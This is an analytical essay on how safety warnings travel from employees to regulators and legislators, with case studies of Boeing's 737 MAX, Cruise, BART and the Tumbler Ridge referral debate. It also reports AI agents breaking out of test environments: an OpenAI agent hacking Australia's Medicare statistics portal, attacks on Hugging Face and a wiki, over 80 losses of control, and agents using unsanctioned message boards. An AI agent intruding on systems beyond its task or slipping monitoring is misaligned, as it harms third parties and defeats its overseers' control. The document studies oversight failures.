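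California divides AI reports in a similar way. Employees' protected reports go to the attorney general, and companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, each office may pass reports to other state agencies but doesn't have to. An employee's warning and a company's incident report about the same model could therefore stay in separate offices, with nobody responsible for comparing them.

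## From the company to a government agency

An agency usually hears about a danger from the company responsible for it. Employees tell managers what they know, managers and lawyers decide what to include in filings or raise in meetings, and officials act on what they are told. Officials can miss an important fact even when nobody lies to them, because the people who deal with the agency are rarely the people who noticed the danger.

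### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, a company's employee can also act for the regulator. The FAA let some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, stay on Boeing's payroll while checking on the agency's behalf whether designs met its rules.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how this worked for Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The report is one party's work, but many of its main findings rest on Boeing's own emails and test documents.

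The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. So Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave false readings, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

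Boeing had evidence of this danger before the MAX entered service in May 2017. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or its customers. The committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share it.

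In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which were central to the crashes that followed. His colleagues dismissed some of his points or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA.

In the terms used for Challenger, he *withheld* the warning from the agency he represented. He may simply have accepted his colleagues' answers. But the committee also cites an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, in which 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that many of the people the FAA relied on were uneasy about that part of their job, though it can't explain his decision.

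Another representative helped keep the FAA's attention off MCAS. According to a June 2013 email, Boeing planned to describe the software as part of an existing function called speed trim. A new function might have led to more certification work and pilot training. The representative agreed with the plan.

### The officials who set pilot training

A separate group at the FAA decided how much training pilots would need to switch from the previous 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted pilots to need no simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator sessions were required.

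In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to let Boeing leave MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, understanding that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. By then Boeing was extending it to low speeds, where it could move the tail much further. In November Forkner discovered the change in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the group, and its final report did not mention MCAS.

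A federal jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. Boeing had admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots deceived the training group. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and the government deferred a criminal charge. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. The Justice Department said at the time of the settlement that senior managers had not facilitated the deception. The House committee blamed the company much more broadly, for what it called a culture of concealment.

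Forkner's messages are the best-known evidence in the case, but they may make the failure look more personal than it was. He could not have told the FAA about the change until he knew of it himself, and Boeing had no reliable way to ensure that the person who briefed the training group had the current design. Vaughan's structural secrecy explains what he said in March 2016, but not why he stayed silent after November.

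On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

The FAA delayed even though it had information about the danger. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software.

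A warning from the authorized representative might also have stopped inside the FAA. The committee found several instances in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency would not address concerns about safety, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people didn't report safety concerns.

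Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. The committee more or less agreed, and concluded that the rules were at fault.

### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

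Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders and lawyers, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives planned to play the video of the crash instead of describing what happened. A poor internet connection interrupted or obscured the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

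| Authority | What Cruise told it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Played video on 3 October. The department said it did not see the dragging and learned of it from another agency; Cruise said it had shown the full video | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Gave an account that left out the dragging, and supplied the full video on 19 October | Penalty of $112,500 in 2024 |
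| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator | Played video with connection problems, then filed written reports that left out the dragging | Penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | Investigated Cruise's report to the federal regulator | Fine of $500,000 and a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024 |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident, when a human driver had hit the woman first. That explanation is believable for the first morning but much weaker for the written reports, which employees had time to check. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence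 a federal investigation.

More than a hundred employees could have corrected the account, but their number made little difference. Only a few were speaking to regulators, and the rest could reasonably have assumed that those few would mention the worst part of the crash. Widespread knowledge of a danger is a poor safeguard if everyone relies on the same few people to report it.

The written crash report was more useful to the authorities than the meetings. Cruise and the Department of Motor Vehicles could argue about how much of a video had played in a meeting, but anyone could see that the report did not mention the dragging. The federal regulator could require this report because it had ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, regardless of fault.

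The fines were small for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis.

### The Medicare breach

Cruise's regulators at least knew there had been an accident. Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its systems only when the company wrote to it 83 days later.

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the events in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), mainly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme,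 and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

The email described a "security vulnerability". It said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and offered a briefing. A careful reader could tell that there had been an intrusion, but the email was written much like the bug reports that outside researchers send, and OpenAI sent it to the address that receives them. In the terms used for Challenger, the warning was *softened*, although OpenAI may have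 softened it by following its ordinary procedure for reporting flaws.

Services Australia lost more time. Its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI could probably have saved most of that time by telephoning a senior official and saying that its agent had broken into a government system.

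Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced the Medicare breach while visiting the United Nations. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

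OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of what its security team called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A search on that scale could well explain the 54 days between the breach and the internal record, but not the 29 days between the record and the email. Koch quotes Sam Altman as saying of the company's delays in disclosing such incidents, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked". This remark acknowledges the problem but doesn't explain what the company was doing in those four weeks. It may have been checking other incidents, taking legal advice or waiting for approval, and its internal messages would show which.

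No one has publicly reported whether anyone at OpenAI argued for telling Australia sooner, so it would be wrong to blame the delay on ignored dissent. The case is still relevant because any employee who wanted to warn the Australians would have needed the company to send the message.

### What outsiders found first

OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, but other incidents became public because of outsiders. In an article openly critical of the company, Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The company also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had hijacked a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found the incident. In late September, The New York Times reported further incidents involving US government agency websites.

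Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI credits its own responders in its technical report, but California alleges in its lawsuit, described below, that by OpenAI's own account it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The first timestamped messages between the two companies should settle this. The answer matters because a company that relies on its victims to detect incidents can't report the ones they miss.

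The incidents that outsiders found first probably overrepresent victims with good security staff. Volunteers who run a small website often can't investigate an attack the way a large company like Hugging Face can, so attacks on small sites may be more likely to remain unknown.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to get the full list. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that had begun with Hugging Face (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

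The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, often without the safeguards it applies to its public models. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it monitored tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

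The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI publicly replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI companies have recognised. The quotation comes from *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of BBC and Guardian reports. The reply may be fair about the wider industry, but it doesn't address the charge of obstruction.

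No court has ruled on these allegations. A company facing possible penalties has a right to dispute the scope of a subpoena, and lawyers commonly start by handing over little. Most of the 80 incidents could also be trivial if "loss of control" includes an agent that briefly reached a blocked web page. The state can't tell which are serious without the details it says OpenAI won't provide.

METR was in a similar position when OpenAI gave it incomplete data, and it got more data by pointing out the gaps. Bonta can ask a judge to compel an answer, which is slower but doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. A lawsuit should also let the state demand internal messages, including any in which employees objected to how the company ran its tests. If the two emails to executives about poor monitoring ever become public in full, it may well be through this case.

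The complaint's cover cites California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could include SB 53. Nuisance law allows a court to order OpenAI to remove a danger, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

### Tumbler Ridge

In one case, OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the authorities about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025.

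According to the newspaper, an automated system had flagged conversations in which the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to possible real-world violence and urged company leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for referral to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also argued that too many referrals could violate people's privacy and distress young people and their families. It contacted the police after the shooting.

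The safety dissent here was about a user rather than a model, and leaders *received and overruled* it. Their reasons were better than they seem in hindsight. Many people write violent fiction or say alarming things to a chatbot, and very few go on to attack anyone. Reporting every such conversation to the police would mostly lead to visits to harmless people.

The weakness was in the word "imminent", because a company that sees only one side of a person's life can rarely tell when, or whether, they will act. OpenAI did not know that Canadian police had been to the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns from it that were later returned. The police had no reason to connect that history with the chats, because they didn't know about them. This fits Barry Turner's third kind of missing information, facts that nobody combines in time. A referral might still have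 changed nothing, since the police had eight months of other chances to intervene.

OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. Altman apologised to the town in April. The policy changed in the direction the dissenting employees wanted, but only after the shooting. The report rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the messages in which the employees made their case, so it isn't clear how strongly they argued or who made the final decision.

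### What the law makes a company report

Laws on AI incidents could take some of these decisions away from company leaders. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European duties for people who work at AI companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
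|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Much the same as California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
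| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

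The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Signatories agree to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten days and other serious harm within 15 days. They must follow up every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report that includes its root cause. Meta did not sign and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

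Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could therefore learn of a danger before anything goes wrong. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so the office may not learn that an employee thinks the assessment is too optimistic.

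### Applying the duties to the Medicare breach

Suppose OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with its own records. If the incident had qualified, California's deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The European code's five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, and New York's 72-hour limit on 15 August if its law had been in force.

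California's law probably did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the breach fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. The only other ground for requiring a report would be that the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. The agent's attack on a third party's server doesn't meet that test unless the agent also hid it from OpenAI in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. The result would very likely be the same under RAISE.

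The European case is closer. An intrusion into a government health portal looks like the "serious cybersecurity breach" in the code. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm done, and a look at non-public statistics with no known loss of personal data may not be serious enough. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that its internal agent was one of these, though that argument would be weaker if the agent ran on a version of a model that Europeans could already buy. The harm also occurred in Australia, which gives the AI Office less reason to pursue it.

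A frontier developer's agent hacked into a national health system's website, and quite possibly no law required the developer to report it to an AI regulator. The federal order that covered Cruise, by contrast, required a company to report a crash even if the injuries were minor and someone else was to blame. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. It would produce many reports of little interest, but officials could then decide for themselves which of OpenAI's 80 incidents mattered.

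Even if OpenAI had met every deadline, its reports would have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim. Services Australia needed the information to close the hole in its server, but it would have had to hope that a foreign authority passed it on. Australia's government now plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027.

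California's 15-day reporting deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors poorly can report late without missing it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and none of those days would have counted toward the 15. The poor monitoring that employees warned executives about would therefore also delay reports to regulators.

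## From staff to legislators, directly or through the press

Employees who doubt that their company will tell an agency about a danger can tell legislators about it, either directly or through the press. Legislators can question the company in public or change the law. But few of them can judge a technical dispute, and most of their powers are slow to use.

### Three engineers at BART

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, planned to have computers control its trains' speed. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, thought that the contractor, Westinghouse, was not testing the automatic controls properly and that BART was not supervising Westinghouse. They told their managers, with little effect.

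In November 1971 three engineers at BART took their doubts to Daniel Helix, a member of its board, and gave him an unsigned memo. A private consultant, Edward Burfine, wrote a report that supported them. Helix showed the material to other directors and a local newspaper. In February 1972 the board heard Burfine and voted 10 to 2 to back management. BART fired all three engineers in early March.

After the board overruled the warning and management punished the people who gave it, the California Society of Professional Engineers took the warning to the state legislature, whose analyst, A. Alan Post, investigated. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a train sped up when it should have slowed down and ran off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. A faulty crystal in the train's electronics had changed the speed command. Post's report, published in November,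 strongly criticized how BART had handled safety and its contractors.

The engineers had complained that poor testing would leave faults in the system, and they were largely right, though they hadn't predicted that particular fault. They suffered heavily for complaining. When managers asked who was behind the memo, they had denied any part in it, which weakened their later lawsuit, and they settled for a reported $75,000 between them.

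The legislature's report helped establish who had been right, but it came a year after the engineers approached Helix and about five weeks after the accident.

### What a legislature can do with a warning

The table uses the US Congress and California's legislature as examples.

| Power | Who can use it | How long it takes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Days to send; OpenAI took three weeks to answer one in August 2026 | Nothing |
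| Hearing | A committee, usually at its chair's decision | About 15 weeks from the *Right to Warn* letter to a Senate hearing in 2024 | Public answers from witnesses who agree to come |
| Subpoena | A committee majority, or its chair where the rules allow | Weeks to agree; months or years if the recipient fights it | Documents and testimony |
| Law | Majorities in both chambers and the executive's signature, or enough votes to override a veto | About 23 months from the introduction of California's first frontier AI bill to the start of its successor, SB 53 | Whatever the law requires, usually only from then on |

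Members of Congress can also make a leaked memo public by reading it into the official record, and they cannot be sued for doing so. This protection does not extend to the employee who supplied the memo.

A minority party can write letters and make speeches, but it normally can't schedule a hearing or issue a subpoena. In the House of Representatives, minority members can call their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, but only if the majority schedules the hearing. Nineteen House Democrats therefore had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings at which AI chief executives would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

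Minority members can propose a subpoena, but they need votes from the majority party to pass it. Summer Lee, who signed that letter, got them in July 2025, when several Republicans on a House subcommittee voted with Democrats to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. This rarely happens, and a company can usually tell from a letter's signatures whether the signers could force it to answer.

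Who signs the inquiry also affects whether a false answer can be prosecuted. Knowingly making a false statement to Congress can be a crime, but for this kind of inquiry the law covers only investigations conducted under the authority of a committee or similar body. A false reply to a subcommittee's inquiry could therefore be prosecuted, but the same reply to a few individual members probably couldn't.

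### The first AI letters and hearings

Legislators had been asking about dissent at OpenAI for two years before the Hugging Face breach. In a July 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked the company how it dealt with employees' safety concerns. One of their questions was "Have OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices?" The accurate answer was yes, if the five people who later spoke to Reuters are right that staff had been raising such concerns since before ChatGPT's launch.

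Other letters followed the whistleblowers' complaint about OpenAI's contracts. Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August after obtaining a copy of a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both of Massachusetts, asked Altman about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers. Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill nine months after writing to Altman, and two years after writing to him, Congress had still not passed it.

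Employees and former employees of AI companies tried to influence California's decision on SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In August 2024 two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once there was a bill. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill.

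Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The employees' letter was mostly about how severe the risks were and didn't address this objection to the bill's design. Newsom also appointed experts to advise on a replacement. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a version of the whistleblower protection the employees had wanted, though it is hard to say how much their letter contributed.

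Saunders also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, alongside former OpenAI director Helen Toner and former employees of Google and Meta. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim was more useful to legislators than a general warning because they could ask OpenAI whether it was true and when the company had fixed the problem.

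The hearing did not lead directly to a law. But Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, were among the first senators to question OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

### Greg Casar's question

Two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring months before that breach. We can trace their warning through Congress almost to the day because Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published his letters. In the first (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 29 members asked Altman 23 questions. In the sixth, they asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that something like this could happen.

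| Date in 2026 | Handover | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 29 House members to Altman | They asked whether anyone had warned the company, and what it did in response |
| 31 August | OpenAI to Casar | The reply did not mention the employees' emails |
| 2 September | Casar to Altman | He listed nine unanswered matters, but the question about warnings was not among them |
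| 29 September | The New York Times to the public | The newspaper reported the emails and the executives' response |
| 29 October | 20 House Democrats to Altman | They cited the emails and asked for answers by 13 November |
| 13 November | Deadline for OpenAI | No reply is known to have become public |

OpenAI *withheld* the warning from Casar, in the sense used for Challenger, but this doesn't establish why. The executives who received the emails may have helped draft the reply, or a lawyer who hadn't heard of the emails may have written it. The drafts and the names of the people who reviewed them would show which happened.

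The reply relied heavily on other documents. Casar (2026) writes that OpenAI referred him to its own conference presentation and blog post, METR and Redwood Research's investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. METR could not have answered his sixth question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident. A developer can therefore narrow an evaluator's scope and then offer the evaluator's report to a legislator whose question falls outside that scope.

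Casar noticed the limits on METR's dates and data and called the reply insufficient, but his follow-up letter would have been a good place to repeat the question about warnings. He demanded full answers to the first letter by 15 September, which technically covered that question. However, a company choosing what to answer would naturally start with the nine matters he had listed. A separate letter asking only whether anyone had warned OpenAI, and requesting copies of any warnings, would have been harder to avoid.

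The newspaper reported the emails 50 days after Casar first asked. In his October letter, Casar also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to say whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. Constantin adds that the members wanted OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

OpenAI may have answered privately by 13 November, but Rep. Casar would probably have published a later reply. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) linked to both companies' August replies within two days of OpenAI's. He also judged Anthropic's reply about its own security incidents insufficient, so both companies gave members less than they had asked for.

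Republican chairmen were better placed. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In September, Hawley opened an investigation as chairman of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The subcommittee is not known to have published any findings.

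Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI let its tests continue. He wrote in a letter, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), that by May 2026 "OpenAI knew" its agents were using unsanctioned message boards. According to the company's chronology, an internal team had seen a message board in May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not realize it existed. Legislators would learn more by asking which employees knew and whom they told. Treating the company as a single person is reasonable when deciding who is liable, but it can hide the handover where the information was lost.

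In a letter, Senator Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures and that its newest model was harder to audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). As a minority senator, he could publicise the problem but couldn't make OpenAI give METR more access.

### A petition that the executives signed

Employees have also addressed the government collectively. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

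The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day and later reached 1,171. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, and that it did not yet call for a slowdown.

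Most of this isn't safety dissent as defined at the start, because many of the people in charge agreed with the statement. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. But the joint statement named no bill, agency or deadline, so legislators could endorse it without taking any specific action. The SB 1047 letter, by contrast, asked the governor to sign a particular bill by a certain date, and he vetoed it.

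Critics of the leading AI companies have long argued that such appeals serve the companies' interests. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival companies of using fear of AI to win rules that would suppress open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

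The criticism is plausible for a petition of this kind. Government limits on the pace of development could protect the leading companies, and calling for limits makes a company look responsible without requiring it to change anything. But executives who sincerely wanted to slow down, as long as their competitors did too, would ask for much the same thing.

A better test is whether employees are asking for something their employer opposes. The SB 1047 letter passes because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and staff from all three signed. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, so the leading companies would have borne most of its burden. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't pass, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, and legislators should treat it more as a statement of industry policy than as a warning from inside. The statement also gave its signatories little protection.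 According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing". OpenAI fired her about nine weeks after the statement appeared, for what it called mishandling sensitive information.

### The resignations and the Axios report

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He told CBS News that AI development did not look very different from science fiction films (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

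Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people who build them. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

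The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. It credits the post with uniting three senators, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Coxon more likely drew attention to work already under way, since the article appeared on 12 September, only days after the post, and senators usually need longer than that to negotiate a bill.

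His effect on Hawley's inquiry is easier to see. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that the senator used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. Using these general warnings to justify questions about a specific incident was sensible, because a committee can ask for the records of a test that went wrong but can't subpoena evidence of what a future model might do.

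Coxon was also due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, at the invitation of its Speaker, Julie Menin. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council was considering a package of AI safeguards. A city council has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, but it can question the company's representatives and a former insider at the same hearing, which members of Congress had asked for without success.

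By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job made him an unusually valuable potential witness, though no committee is known to have asked for his account. He could describe what his team had wanted to put in a report and what was published, and a committee could check his account against the drafts.

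In November Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, says the report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Both companies had acknowledged safety challenges and indicated they were willing to slow some of their work.

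Four senators responded within about a day. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the following year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress must act, and Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in advanced AI development. All four sat with the minority, so none could schedule a hearing on the report. Anonymity protected the sources, but without a name, a document or a particular model to ask about, a committee had little to put in a subpoena.

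### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The argument for leaving is strong for people who mainly work on making models more capable, because their work speeds up what they fear and their presence helps the company present itself as careful. Former employees can also speak to legislators without risking their jobs, although confidentiality agreements may still limit what they can say.

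The usual reply is that departures remove the people who can see the risk. Korbak and colleagues, who did not choose to leave, wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". An outsider could not have written the emails about monitoring at OpenAI, because only employees knew how the company ran its tests. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Saunders could describe OpenAI's security up to early 2024, when he left, but could not say whether the company had fixed it since.

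Departures may also leave the company with staff who are easier to manage, as Albert Hirschman's account of exit implies. A threat to leave works better when many people make it together and attach a demand, as OpenAI's employees did to bring Altman back in 2023. Coxon and Robinson left separately, and neither company is known to have changed a test or delayed a release in response.

Coxon's case suggests that an employee who resigns and one who stays can help each other. Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon's post as the view of a disillusioned former employee, but Hubinger's reply made that much harder because he still worked there and had access to current research. Hubinger might never have stated his estimate so publicly without a resignation to respond to.

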